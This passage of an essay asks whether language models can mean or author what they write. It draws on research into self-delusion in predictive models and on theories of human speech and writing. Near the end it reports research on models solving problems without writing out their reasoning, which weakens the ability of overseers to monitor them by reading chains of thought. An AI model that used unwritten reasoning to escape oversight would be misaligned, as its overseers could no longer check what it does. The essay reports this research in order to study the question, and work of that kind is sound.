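Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as an expert's choice, the choice multiplies the odds that machine 3 is best, rather than any one other machine, by 0.6/0.1, or 6. The loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. The odds therefore double, even though the only real evidence was a loss. If the model treats the choice as an intervention, the factor of 6 disappears and the odds fall to a third of their starting value.

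In one of the three runs where the model treated its choices as evidence, it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, even though machine 1 was the best, and won only five times. In another it mostly played machine 2, and in the third it happened to settle on machine 1. When it treated its choices as interventions, it mainly played machine 1 in the last five rounds of all three runs.

Ortega and colleagues compare the remedy to how the brain recognizes the body's own movements. When the motor system sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then avoid mistaking the person's movements for outside events. Scientists suspect that this is why people can't tickle themselves. The comparison helps separate what a person does from what happens to them, but it is a weaker guide to intention, because the copy identifies a movement as the person's own without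 showing whether they had a reason for making it.

### Predicting one's own later choices

The same confusion can affect what comes next. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose later, and a player who starts with a diamond but later chooses a heart loses. The best strategy is to choose diamonds throughout.

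Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, and someone asks it to continue as a player who will win. Random players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they have to choose two more diamonds by luck. Those who start with a heart win half the time. One in three winners started with a diamond, so the model does so only a third of the time. Yet if it did start with a diamond, it would choose diamonds in the remaining rounds too, because every winner who started with a diamond did. The model usually avoids the best opening because its first-move probabilities are based on players who chose their later moves at random.

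Bratman emphasises that intentions let people coordinate with their future selves. Someone who plans to choose three diamonds can choose the first because she intends to choose the other two. The model estimates its future choices as if they were someone else's, so it passes up an option that its own later choices would make safe. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

### When the error disappears

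Self-delusion arises only when something hidden from the model influenced the people whose behaviour it learned from. If the context shows where the prize is before the model chooses, treating its choice as evidence and treating it as an intervention lead to the same conclusions. Ortega and colleagues think that in many practical settings the context will reveal enough to make the error negligible. If the tenant tells an assistant that her boiler has failed three times and she wants a new one by Christmas, the assistant's own sentence saying so adds no information. If she doesn't mention how many times it failed and the assistant writes "three", it may then treat its own guess as evidence about the boiler.

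Training can also teach a model the distinction. In the method Ortega and colleagues propose, the model first gives its probabilities for what an expert would do. Software then draws the model's own action and adds it to the history. The expert reveals what they would have done at that point, and the training program penalises the model for giving that action a low probability. Over many cases, the model learns how an expert would act after the model's own actions, which are not evidence of anything hidden. Events in the world still count as evidence, and the model learns to predict them in the usual way.

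The method needs an expert who knows the hidden facts and can respond to the model's actions. Recordings aren't enough, because if the model opens box 2 in a case where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Douglas and colleagues likewise argue that neither a larger model nor more of the same data would help, because the model isn't failing to predict its data. A perfect predictor of the random card players would still open with a heart two-thirds of the time.

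According to Douglas and colleagues, retraining the model on what happened when it acted does help. For language models, this means training on text that the model itself generated (on-policy text), as much of post-training already does. In the card game, every sequence in the model's first round of play that starts with a diamond wins. After learning from this round, the model starts with a diamond half the time, then two-thirds of the time, then four-fifths, with the odds doubling each round. The paper proves that repeated retraining leads to the best strategy in a general class of simple decision problems, and tests the idea on small games but not on large language models.

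Large models seem to have a related problem. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that they become more likely to make a mistake when their earlier turns contain mistakes. In its experiments, which varied the share of errors in the history and measured accuracy at turn 100, larger models were no less susceptible. A person who discovers that her last few sums were wrong has a reason to be more careful with the next one, but if the task is to predict how the text will continue, those errors are evidence that the next sum will be wrong too. However, according to a summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappears when the models write out their reasoning before answering, which suggests that the problem depends on how a model is used and not on next-token prediction as such.

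### Whether this is a difference in kind

Estimating what someone will do differs in kind from choosing what to do, but a next-token predictor can learn to act on that distinction. A model that has learned to treat its own words as interventions is still predicting tokens. Self-delusion therefore doesn't establish the difference in kind that critics of language models need, even though it comes from how a purely predictive system works and better prediction of the same data doesn't remove it. People also both predict and choose, as the tenant did when she told her friend about the boiler and the landlord.

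Respecting that distinction is neither sufficient nor necessary for intention. A program could open one of the two boxes at random and correctly treat the prize's location as still uncertain, although it had no aim in opening that box. Conversely, a gambler who picks a lottery number and then becomes convinced that it must win has made the mistake that Ortega and colleagues describe, but he still picked the number intentionally, and he can say why he bought the ticket.

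## How human writing and speech come about

The tenant had decided to ask for a new boiler before she typed "and I", but she probably hadn't chosen her words. Psychologists disagree about how people get from a decision like hers to a sentence. In one family of theories, speakers settle what they want to say and then find words for it, while in the other, the available words help settle what they want to say. Most people have the first picture in mind when they contrast a writer with a language model. If the second is closer to the truth, people often begin a sentence without a finished meaning to express, and lacking one could not by itself disqualify a model as an author.

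### From a message to a sentence

The best-known theory of the first kind comes from the Dutch psycholinguist Willem Levelt. In *Producing spoken language*, he divides speaking into stages. He reports that researchers largely agree on the stages but dispute how much the later ones influence the earlier ones. Suppose the tenant rings her landlord, mentions that the boiler has failed three times and says, "I'd like you to replace it."

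She starts with a communicative intention, since she wants him to recognise that she is asking for a new boiler. A component that Levelt calls the conceptualizer turns this into a message. It settles what to mention and in what order, and takes account of what the landlord already knows, so she can refer to the boiler again without describing it. The message isn't in words yet, but it contains only concepts that her language has words for. (English, for example, has no single word for a dead tree.)

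Each concept then activates a word. "Replace" carries grammatical information, such as that somebody does the replacing and something is replaced, and she builds the sentence from these requirements, roughly from left to right. Next she retrieves the sounds and arranges them in syllables. In "replace it", the final "s" sound of "replace" moves into the next syllable, giving "re-pla-sit". She then retrieves the practised mouth and throat movements for these syllables and speaks.

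Meanwhile, she monitors her own speech with the same system she uses to understand other people. It works on her inner speech as well as on what she says aloud, so she might catch "repair" before she says it or correct it afterwards.

These stages overlap because each can start from an incomplete result of the one before. The tenant may be pronouncing "I'd like you" while she is still preparing the rest of the message. Levelt's theory therefore requires only that each part of the message come before the words that express it, not that the whole thought be complete before the first word.

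Chance also has a role in the theory. Levelt, in *The ability to speak* (1995), describes a model of word choice by a colleague, Ardi Roelofs. When someone sees a picture of a sheep, the concept strongly activates the word "sheep" and weakly activates "goat", because both animals give milk and have other things in common. At any moment, the probability of selecting a word is its share of the total:

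P("sheep") = activation of "sheep" / activation of all words together

If "sheep" had an activation of 99, "goat" had 1 and no other word was active, the speaker would have a 1% chance of selecting "goat". Real speakers select the wrong word less than once in a thousand times. As the model predicts, people in experiments took longer to name a picture of a sheep when they also saw or heard the word "goat" than when they saw or heard "house".

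The software around a language model also draws words at random from weighted options, so randomness in word choice doesn't separate models from people. If Levelt is right, the important question is what sets the weights, and for the tenant it is mainly a concept in a message she has already prepared.

But Levelt considers the conceptualizer, where the message comes from, the least understood part of the theory. Researchers have had some success explaining how people order what they say. When Levelt's team asked people to describe networks of coloured dots so that someone else could draw them, the speakers followed a connected path, took the simplest branch first and then went back to the last junction they had passed. A few lines of code reproduce this behaviour, but they don't explain why anybody decides to say one thing rather than another. Levelt concedes that treating the choice of content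 as the work of a single separate component is an oversimplification.

### Writers who change their goals

Writers have more time to plan than speakers do, and they can describe some of their planning to researchers. In 1981 Linda Flower and John Hayes published a theory of writing with three processes: planning, translating ideas into words, and reviewing. Thomson (2026), in *the process of writing*, stresses that these are not successive stages. A writer may plan in the middle of a sentence, or revise an idea before writing any of it down.

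Flower and Hayes based this on recordings of people who said their thoughts aloud as they wrote. They classified the remarks, many of which revealed a goal or a standard. In *Writing as Problem Solving*, Hayes and Flower (1980) report that one writer decided, "For 10-year-olds, we better keep this simple". They concluded that writers pursue goals throughout, and that writing can change those goals. The tenant, for example, might have sat down intending to demand another repair, read her own words about three failures since October, and realised that she had grounds to ask for a new boiler instead.

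Thinking aloud gives better evidence about writers' goals than about how they form sentences. Baaijen and Galbraith, in *Discovery Through Writing*, point out that researchers who used the method treated putting ideas into words as a single process, and that having to talk may disrupt the writing or make it more deliberate than usual. Hayes, in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, later removed planning and reviewing from the theory's list of basic processes. In the revised version, a writer proposes an idea, puts it into language, writes it down and evaluates the result, and making a written plan involves all four steps. Ideas still come before the words for them in this version, though the writer can repeat the steps many times in a paragraph.

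### Phrases that compete

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that message-first theories leave the hardest part of speaking unexplained. Suppose a man wants to insult someone, and his conceptualizer issues the order "Tell him his feet are too big". If the order is in English, most of the work has been done before the process the theory describes begins. If it is in some inner code, something must have chosen the right expressions in that code, and that choice needs explaining as much as the choice of English words did. Dennett calls the imagined inner author, who already has the finished meaning, the Central Meaner, and thinks it doesn't exist.

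Dennett's alternative draws on Pandemonium, an early AI program by Oliver Selfridge. In Edge's *Intuition Pumps*, Dennett recalls that the program consisted of many semi-independent processes, or "demons", which all responded to a problem at once. He applies the idea to speech in a deliberate caricature, in which a man starts making noise for no good reason. Simple processes in the man's brain turn the noise into English-sounding gibberish, then into stock phrases and finally into several candidate sentences, including "Read any good books lately?" and a threat to knock another man's teeth down his throat. He says "Your feet are too big!" because nothing better turns up, and he finds out what he is going to say when his audience does.

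Dennett expects the truth to lie between this competition and a strict chain of command, but closer to the competition. Communicative intentions would then be "as much an effect of the process as a cause". His example is a line usually credited to Abraham Lincoln, that you can fool "some of the people all the time". It could mean that certain people can always be fooled, or that at any given moment there is somebody you can fool. Perhaps Lincoln meant one of these, but Dennett suggests he may never have noticed the difference and simply liked how the sentence sounded.

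Freud described a speaker who invited those present to "hiccup" to the health of their chief instead of "drink" (the two German words are similar). Freud attributed the slip to a hidden wish to ridicule the chief. The AI researchers Lawrence Birnbaum and Gregg Collins observed that nobody planning an insult would have chosen "hiccup" in advance. If Freud was right about the wish, it must have influenced the choice only after the similar sound had made the word available. The example illustrates well how words could help shape a message, but it is no stronger as evidence than Freud's diagnosis.

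### What picks the winner

Competition between phrases doesn't explain why the winning phrase suits the speaker. The tenant could produce thousands of grammatical English sentences, most of which wouldn't help with her boiler. Something has to favour "replace it" over a question about books, and that something looks a lot like the intention that was supposed to emerge from the competition.

Dennett anticipates this and asks how anyone could judge such a tournament. He answers that it has many judges. These are processes that carry content, such as what the tenant remembers about the boiler and what she wants. Each makes some phrases more likely to win, but none could determine a whole sentence alone. A phrase that comes easily to mind can also change what she is trying to say. Once her intention has taken shape, she can check the rest of the sentence against it.

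This reply removes the single inner author but still relies on purposes. The tenant's wish for a working boiler has to influence the competition from early on, even if nothing has yet settled whether she will ask or demand. Dennett admits that nobody had built a detailed model of speech of this kind, and calls the choice between the two pictures an empirical question.

Some experiments that Levelt had reviewed counted against Dennett's view, because how easily people could find a word did not affect the message they tried to express. Dennett replies that the tasks, such as describing a picture as fast as possible, left little room for inventive speech. That may be right, but it is not evidence for his own view. Dennett also allows that Levelt's stages could be correct if a competition takes place inside the conceptualizer. The two theories would then mostly describe different parts of the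 process.

The tenant could still have an intention even if phrases do compete in her brain. In a critical review of *Consciousness Explained* that shares the book's title, Sedivy (1995) objects to Dennett's use of facts about brain processes to revise our view of a person's conscious experience. The same objection would also apply to revising our view of what the tenant intends. Dennett is less radical here than he sounds, since he still thinks the winning words carry out an intention, provided we attribute it to the whole person and not to a part inside her.

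If people can mean what they say without an inner author, lacking one can't be what stops a language model from meaning anything. A better question is whether a model has anything like the tenant's wish, which makes the tenant more likely to use some words than others because of what they would achieve.

### Slips and corrections

Speech errors are among the best evidence that people mean to say something particular when they talk. Levelt quotes a speaker who said "Don't burn your toes". The sentence itself is fine, and it counts as a mistake only because the speaker meant "fingers".

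Another speaker said that Seymour "sliced the knife with a salami". The grammar is correct, but the nouns are swapped. "Knife" belonged at the end of the sentence, so the speaker must have had it ready before reaching that point. Speakers also look ahead in ordinary pronunciation. In an example Dennett takes from Levelt, people stress the second syllable of "sixteen" when it ends a sentence but the first in "sixteen dollars", so they must already have some information about the next word.

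Slips of the tongue also show that existing words influence speech, apart from what the speaker means to say. People are more likely to say "barn door" when they mean "darn bore" than to say "bart doard" when they mean "dart board". Both errors swap the same sounds, but only the first produces real words.

When the speaker who said "toes" goes back and says "fingers", she must be comparing her words with something. Dennett once thought this proved that the brain had a fixed point where meaning was settled. A mistake before that point would change what the speaker meant, while a later one would affect only how she expressed it. He later decided that he had confused two claims. Every correction needs some standard, but corrections needn't all use the same one, even within a single sentence.

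Dennett supports this with an experience he had as a stand-in baseball umpire. He jerked his thumb up, the signal for "out", while shouting "Safe!" When the players asked which he had meant, he didn't know. He went with the word because he had more practice at speaking than at signalling, but anyone watching could have reasoned the same way.

He also cites jargon aphasia, a disorder in which people speak fluent nonsense, apparently without distress, as a sign that the brain can produce speech without coherent direction. Levelt told him of research suggesting that at least some of these patients are anxious to communicate and repeat themselves in the hope of succeeding.

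The umpire's case is unusual. Someone who says "toes" for "fingers" normally has no doubt about which word was the slip. It is hard to explain how she can correct herself unless she was already aiming at something when the wrong word came out, although she need not have had the whole message in mind before she began.

### Finding out what to say by saying it

A speaker may also reach a thought by talking. The German writer Heinrich von Kleist described this in an essay of about 1805 on how thoughts gradually form during speech. When he was stuck on a problem, he would explain it to his sister. He began with only a vague idea of what he was looking for, but once he had started a sentence he had to finish it, and he often found the answer in doing so.

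Kleist's most famous example is from June 1789, when an official asked the French deputies whether they had heard the king's order to disperse. The Count of Mirabeau first politely confirmed that they had, and ended by declaring that only bayonets would move them. Kleist was certain, though he could not have known, that Mirabeau had not been thinking of bayonets when he began to speak. Many people will recognise the experience of starting to speak without knowing how they will finish.

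The psychologist David Galbraith has developed a theory of how this might work in writing, described in *The Work of Writing* (Galbraith and Baaijen, 2018). In this theory, much of what a writer knows about a topic is stored as the strengths of connections in a network, rather than as ready-made ideas. The network produces an idea when the topic activates it, but the writer can put only part of that idea into a sentence. The sentence then acts as new input to the network and leads to another, which may qualify or contradict the first.

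The connections don't change during a writing session, so this part of the theory resembles a language model, whose weights stay fixed while the growing text alters what comes next. Galbraith's theory differs from a language model in two ways. Writing an idea down suppresses it, which lets the remaining ideas come forward. Writers also have a second memory system from which they can deliberately retrieve individual ideas and rearrange them for a reader.

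One participant in the pair's research was writing about whether dependence on the internet was a good development. She had listed good and bad effects but had no conclusion. She asked herself whether we should ban all internet use, answered no, and remembered an advertising slogan about drinking in moderation. She tried the idea out on health insurance forms and online games, and arrived at "enjoy the internet but in moderation". Then she pasted the phrase in as her title and deleted the paragraphs that had led her to it. She had intended to reach a conclusion, but she can't have intended that one before she thought of it. It became her view when she adopted it, and she then used it to judge the rest of the article.

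In 1992, Galbraith looked for this effect by comparing people who tend to adapt what they say to their audience with people who tend to express their own attitudes whatever the situation. Those who express their own attitudes came up with few new ideas after making notes but many after writing a full text, and the more new ideas they had, the more they felt their understanding had improved. Those who adapt to their audience had more new ideas after making notes, but the number was unrelated to how much they felt their understanding had improved. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how they judge their own understanding, so the comparison is only weak evidence about what happens during drafting.

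Baaijen and Galbraith later used software to log every keystroke as students wrote an article on whether growing dependence on computers and the internet was good. They recruited 84 Dutch students and analysed 78 of them. The students first spent ten minutes listing ideas. Half then had five minutes to sum up their opinion in one sentence, while the others used the time to make a structured outline. All had half an hour to write. They rated their knowledge of the topic on a seven-point scale before and after.

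Among students who began with a one-sentence plan, those who wrote more spontaneously, pausing briefly and then making changes as they typed, reported larger gains in understanding. Among those with an outline, spontaneous writing was associated with a decline. Students who reworked the overall structure of their article also tended to report gains. But Baaijen and Galbraith did not find that gaining understanding led to good prose. Among students with a one-sentence plan who moved around in their text, those who composed each sentence carefully wrote the best articles.

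The researchers assigned the plans at random but not the writing styles, so growing understanding might have caused the spontaneous typing instead of resulting from it. The theory has more trouble with a finding in Baaijen, Galbraith and De Glopper (2010), in *Writing*, which apparently reports the same experiment. As the theory predicts, the students' average rating of their knowledge rose after a one-sentence plan and not after an outline, but the two groups listed about the same number of new ideas. Within the one-sentence group, students whose rating stayed the same listed more new ideas (7.8 on average) than students whose rating rose (4.9).

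Baaijen and colleagues suggest that the extra ideas came from deliberate planning and so did not deepen anyone's understanding, but they proposed this after seeing the results. The experiments make it fairly plausible that drafting from a loose plan changes how well people feel they understand a topic. They are weaker evidence that drafting produces the ideas, and Galbraith and Baaijen accept that ordinary problem-solving during writing might explain the findings.

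### Producing and interpreting in language models

In both families of theory, speaking is more than listening in reverse. A speaker has a purpose, whereas a listener has to work out someone else's. Experiments can detect the difference. Given the opening "Anna annoyed Beth because she", people asked whom "she" refers to choose the subject, Anna, more often than people writing their own continuation choose to write about Anna. A language model uses the same network to process a text and to continue it, so one might expect it to show no such gap.

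*Production and Perception in LLMs* (Marklová, Milička and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Lam and colleagues gave models this kind of task. Some larger models showed a gap in the same direction as people's, but it was smaller and often vanished or reversed when the researchers reworded the question.

In July 2026 Marklová and colleagues tried a method that doesn't depend on a model's answers to questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, write poems on 1,089 subjects, each an animal or a pair of animals, and recorded the probability it gave to each token. Then they fed the same poems back to the model after a different request and recorded the probabilities again. The new request either asked for a poem in another way or presented the poem and asked for a rating or an opinion.

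Across four requests to write and three to judge, switching from writing to judging changed the probabilities by an average of 0.035, about 1.8 times as much as switching between two requests to write. In four other models, including three that had been through post-training, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2.1. The difference was greatest at the start of a poem and shrank as the text grew longer. The probabilities for writing and judging were still very similar, with correlations of at least 0.97 in Llama, and Marklová and colleagues say it is unclear how meaningful the difference is.

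A simpler explanation is possible. A request to rate a poem implies that the poem already exists and that someone else probably wrote it, and the poems people submit for an opinion may differ from those an assistant writes on request. A system that only estimates the next token should adjust its estimates to reflect this, as Andreas's encyclopedia network did for different types of author. The models also did not have to interpret anything, because the experiment measured only the probabilities of the poem's tokens and never collected a rating. To find the human difference in a model, researchers would need to look for something like Levelt's message, which is present before the words and helps select them.

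## The objection from private, revised and unexpressed thought

The tenant's letter to her landlord doesn't show that she wrote it three times, or that she thought about withholding the rent and decided not to mention it. Nor does it mention the cold shower that she kept remembering as she typed. Language models learn to write from finished texts like hers, and some people conclude that they miss most of what an author does. Their argument is roughly this:

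1. A person's text results from thinking, most of which isn't in the text.
2. A language model learns from the text alone.
3. So the model learns to imitate what authors produce, and doesn't learn to author.

The conclusion follows only if nobody could learn the thinking from its results, and how plausible that is depends on what is missing. She never put the thought of the cold shower into words. She wrote her first two drafts but deleted them. She could easily have written the threat about the rent, but left it out to avoid antagonising the landlord.

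Deleted drafts would be easier to supply to a model than unexpressed thoughts, since a developer could record what people type and train the model on the recordings. Some developers already train models on programmers' version histories, which show what someone replaced and when. If drafts were all that a model lacked, better data would fix the problem and the difference would not be one of kind. But a recording of a writer's typing would not include what she thought in the shower. It might include a threat she typed and then deleted, but not her reason for deleting it.

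### What finished texts leave out

The Dutch researchers who logged students' keystrokes could see every pause and deletion. Singh, Chukharev and Torrance also tracked where 30 undergraduates looked while each wrote two short essays. The students sometimes hesitated, for example at the start of a sentence, and looked back at their text. They rarely reread it properly, and their eyes mostly jumped between individual words and phrases. The researchers doubt that the students were looking for mistakes. In an earlier experiment, writers who couldn't look back paused for longer between sentences, which suggests that looking back helps people decide what to write next.

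To test this, the researchers gave GPT-4 the essay question and the student's paragraph so far, and asked it to continue. In some prompts they also listed the words the student had looked at just before continuing, and described them as particularly important. With this list, GPT-4's continuation was closer in meaning to what the student wrote. A finished essay contains those words but does not show that the student went back to them.

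The other prompts listed no words, so perhaps any list of words from the paragraph would have helped. The researchers accept that the result may be trivial. If it holds up, it also gives some support to the other side, because part of the thinking behind a sentence would then consist of going back to words on the page, which a language model also has in its input.

In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang describes the hidden part of writing as a very large number of choices. A fiction writer chooses almost every word, consciously or not, so a 10,000-word story takes about 10,000 choices. Someone who gives a program a 100-word prompt makes about 100. The program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging other writers' choices, which Chiang thinks makes the prose bland, or by imitating one writer, which makes it derivative. Chiang also thinks the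 small choices matter as much as the large ones. Replacing every sentence of a good thriller with another that meant the same would probably make the book less entertaining.

This is a good reason not to credit the person who typed the prompt, but a weaker reason to deny that the model is an author, because the model also chooses thousands of words. Those choices aren't an average in any simple sense. A model of Andreas's imaginary encyclopedia starts with a mixture of possible authors, but the words it has already produced soon narrow the mixture to one. Because Chiang counts unconscious choices, he can't require a writer to have thought about each word. His argument works only if the tenant's choices are constrained by something that doesn't constrain the model's.

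In an earlier essay, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), Chiang had suggested that this might be the vague dissatisfaction that comes with a writer's first draft. She is aware that the draft doesn't yet say what she wants it to say, and this awareness directs her rewriting. The tenant might read "I want you to replace it", feel that it sounds rude, and try something else before she can say what is wrong. Chiang's view of image generators is consistent with this. He thinks someone who controlled such a program closely enough could deserve to be called an artist, and he mentions the film director Bennett Miller. Miller generated more than 100,000 images to arrive at 20 for an exhibition, so most of his work consisted of rejecting images that visitors never saw.

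Thoughts that never become words are harder to study. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives people a beeper that sounds at random moments and asks them to describe what they were experiencing just before it went off. *The phenomena of inner experience* (Heavey and Hurlburt, 2008) reports results from 30 students using this method, with inner speech in about a quarter of the moments. About as many contained what Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking, where someone has a definite thought without words or images, such as wondering whether a friend will arrive in his car or his truck. The students differed a lot from one another. Sceptics doubt that people can describe their experience this accurately. The study also sampled moments from daily life, not from writing in particular.

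Neuroscience provides evidence that doesn't depend on such reports. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews studies of people whose brain damage has severely impaired both their vocabulary and their grammar. Some of them can still solve mathematical problems, work out what causes what, and understand what another person believes. In brain scans of healthy people, the areas used to understand and produce sentences respond strongly to language, but not to mathematics or to reasoning about other minds, which use other networks. The tenant could therefore realise, without putting it into words, that her landlord would resent a threat.

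These results don't show that she did so without words, because people may often use language for thinking that doesn't require it. Watumull replies in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* that language creates thoughts and is primarily for communicating with oneself. If that were right, much of what a text leaves out would still be linguistic. But Watumull argues from linguistic theory and aesthetics, and the patients are strong evidence against the view that all thinking needs words. Fedorenko and colleagues leave open whether language makes some kinds of thinking easier, and call the evidence complex and controversial.

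The first premise is therefore very likely true, although "most" is hard to measure and the amount left out surely varies. A novelist leaves out far more than someone who types "Running late, sorry".

### Recovering thoughts from a text

Chiang's 2023 essay gives a good reason to doubt that training on results teaches only results. He imagines a file with a million examples of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The best way to compress it would probably be to derive the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which could reproduce every example and solve new ones. Compressing the file well would therefore produce a method, even though the file contains only problems and answers.

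Chiang didn't think that language models had done this. GPT-3 nearly always added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, but its accuracy fell to 10% with five-digit numbers, apparently because it didn't carry the 1. This criticism was fair to GPT-3 but no longer applies to later models. A more lasting problem is that training on results can teach a model a method that produces them without teaching it the method people used, just as a calculator doesn't add the way a child does.

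In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) accept the first premise and describe written text as the compressed result of a much longer process of thought. A person who reads a research paper fills in some of what its author must have been thinking, and the researchers try to get a model to learn in a similar way.

They took 480 million tokens of mathematical text from the web and divided it into passages of about eight sentences. For each passage, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote out background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind it. The researchers then trained TinyLlama, a small base model, on the passages and the reconstructed thoughts, using the ordinary next-token loss. The thought came before its passage in some of the training text, so the model learned to think before writing, and after it in the rest, so the model also learned to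 infer a thought from what someone had written. They tested the trained model on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

| What TinyLlama trained on | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| The original text, repeated | 5.7% |
| About 17 times as much original text, without repetition | 11.2% |
| Paraphrases of the text with reasoning mixed in | 19.4% |
| The original text with separate reconstructed thoughts | 25.4% |

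The reconstructed thoughts helped more than a large amount of additional human writing did. The score fell to 22.4% when the researchers mixed the thoughts with the text instead of keeping them separate and pairing each thought with its passage.

GPT-4o-mini is a much stronger model than TinyLlama, so TinyLlama may simply have learned mathematics from it. Ruan and colleagues reduced this problem in a second experiment, where GPT-4o-mini supplied thoughts only for a smaller starting set and the small model then wrote its own. For each passage X it proposed four possible thoughts, and the software picked one with a probability proportional to this weight:

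weight of thought Z = p(Z) × p(X | Z) / q(Z | X)

Here p(Z) is the probability the model gives the thought before seeing the passage, p(X | Z) is the probability it gives the passage after that thought, and q(Z | X) is the probability that the model proposes the thought after seeing the passage. Dividing by q keeps a thought from being selected just because the model is likely to propose it.

Suppose the passage is the tenant's request for a new boiler. One proposed thought is that repairs haven't lasted, with p(Z) = 0.02, p(X | Z) = 0.3 and q = 0.4, which gives a weight of 0.015. Another is that the landlord enjoys buying boilers. This would explain the request equally well but is much less likely to begin with, so with p(Z) = 0.001 and q = 0.1, its weight is 0.003. The software would therefore give the first thought five times the weight of the second. A new model then trains on the chosen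 thoughts and proposes better ones, and the process repeats. Performance on MATH improved over three rounds.

This procedure doesn't check whether the author had the thought. It favours thoughts that are likely in themselves and that make the text likely. In mathematics this is often enough, because the lines on either side of a missing step largely determine the step. It is harder to infer the tenant's first drafts, or the thoughts she left out, from her letter. She might have considered withholding the rent, calling the council or moving out, and could have written the same letter in each case.

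But a tenant doesn't need to know what another tenant left out to write her own letter. She too learned to write largely from finished texts, without seeing other people's deleted drafts or private worries. If she is an author, it is because she does some thinking of her own, whether or not it matches theirs. Ruan and colleagues show that a model can learn useful reasoning by filling in what texts omit, which casts doubt on the step from the premises to the conclusion. They don't show that the model has its own reasons for what it includes when it writes.

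### Drafts and second thoughts in models

The second premise is also false of current assistants. Besides training models on existing text, developers give them problems whose answers software can check, let them write out their reasoning, and reinforce whatever reasoning led to a correct answer, with no human text as the target. DeepSeek trained a predecessor of its R1 model this way, directly from a base model, and during training the model began to stop partway through solutions and reconsider earlier steps. Its pretraining text presumably included examples of people correcting themselves, so the habit may not have been new, but the model learned from its own attempts when it helped.

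Ordinary sampling cannot remove a word it has already added, so if the model writes "repair" in a letter, the word stays. With a chain of thought, the model can try "repair", reject it and write "replace" in the letter that the user sees. An assistant that can edit files can also write a whole draft, reread it and change a sentence in the middle.

Text-diffusion models start with a passage made entirely of blanks, rather than writing from left to right. They predict all the missing tokens at once, keep the predictions they are most confident about and then predict the rest again. Such a model might choose "Christmas" before it chooses "replace". In the most common design, a token stays once the model has filled it in, but other versions can blank it out again and choose another. That ability to revise answers the objection that a machine can't be an author because it can never go back. But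 these models still learn by predicting hidden words in existing texts, so the objection to learning from finished text remains.

A model can therefore revise, but it is harder to say what directs the revision. Chiang thinks that text from an AI lacks the writer's dissatisfaction. Yet a model sometimes contains information about whether its work is going well. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) studies a model that reasons through a series of internal steps without writing them down. The researchers trained a classifier to predict, from up to 32 of these steps, whether the model's reasoning was correct on arithmetic word problems and programming tasks. The classifier predicted this well, and did better when it had several steps to use.

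An outside classifier can find such a signal even if the model doesn't use it, just as some of Kwon's models represented what a sender wanted but didn't act on it. The tenant's dissatisfaction matters because it makes her change the sentence. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a case from March 2026 in which noticing a fault didn't lead to correcting it. Researchers had told GPT-5.2 not to use the word "XOR" in its reasoning. It used the word several times, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times.

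That failure isn't typical of how models revise their answers. In the same tests, models followed instructions about their final output much better than instructions about their reasoning. When a reasoning model finds an error in a proof and repairs it, the error does direct the change. It is less clear what directs the changes to a letter, which no software can check. The user's request and the preferences from post-training both provide standards. The tenant's standard is what she herself wants to say, and Chiang would probably reply that the model is only meeting someone else's. That objection is about whose aims the text serves, and it would remain even if every draft of every letter were in the training data.

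### Solving problems without writing anything down

Language models can reason without writing their reasoning down, which one might not expect if they had learned only what appears in texts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier models. These times estimate how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model took.

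AISI is interested in this because people oversee AI systems partly by reading their chains of thought. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such oversight possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

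The cause of the improvement bears directly on the argument. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models solve more without written reasoning when their base models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is another way of expressing the average next-token loss:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

Lower perplexity means better prediction of existing text. An average loss of 0.82, for example, is a perplexity of about 2.3, which is the uncertainty of a choice among 2.3 equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post that collects evidence from several sources, also concludes that models that are better at predicting what people wrote tend to be better at working things out without writing.

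The training texts contain plenty of worked solutions, so the models didn't learn to reason from answers alone. But they have learned to do some of this reasoning without writing it down, and that ability seems to have come from training on written text.

The design of the network also matters. An ordinary model puts each token through a fixed number of layers, so writing out its steps gives it more computation to work with. Some newer designs get more computation without the writing. *Hillclimbing perplexity* mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes another design, in which the model goes through several steps of this kind before it answers:

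h_t = F(question, e_1, …, e_t)

e_{t+1} = g(h_t)

F is the network and h_t is its internal state after step t. Normally the software uses h_t to choose a word and feeds that word back in. Here g turns h_t into the next input, e_{t+1}, or passes it on unchanged. After a fixed number of steps, the model starts writing words again. The intermediate steps were never in words, so they aren't deleted drafts.

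### When unwritten computation would count as thought

Computation must be more than hidden to count as private thought. The workings of a pocket calculator are hidden too, and few people would call them private thought. The computation should at least be about the matter at hand and affect what the system goes on to say. If someone could replace the tenant's memories of her boiler with another tenant's memories of a leaking roof without changing the letter, she wasn't writing from her memories of the boiler.

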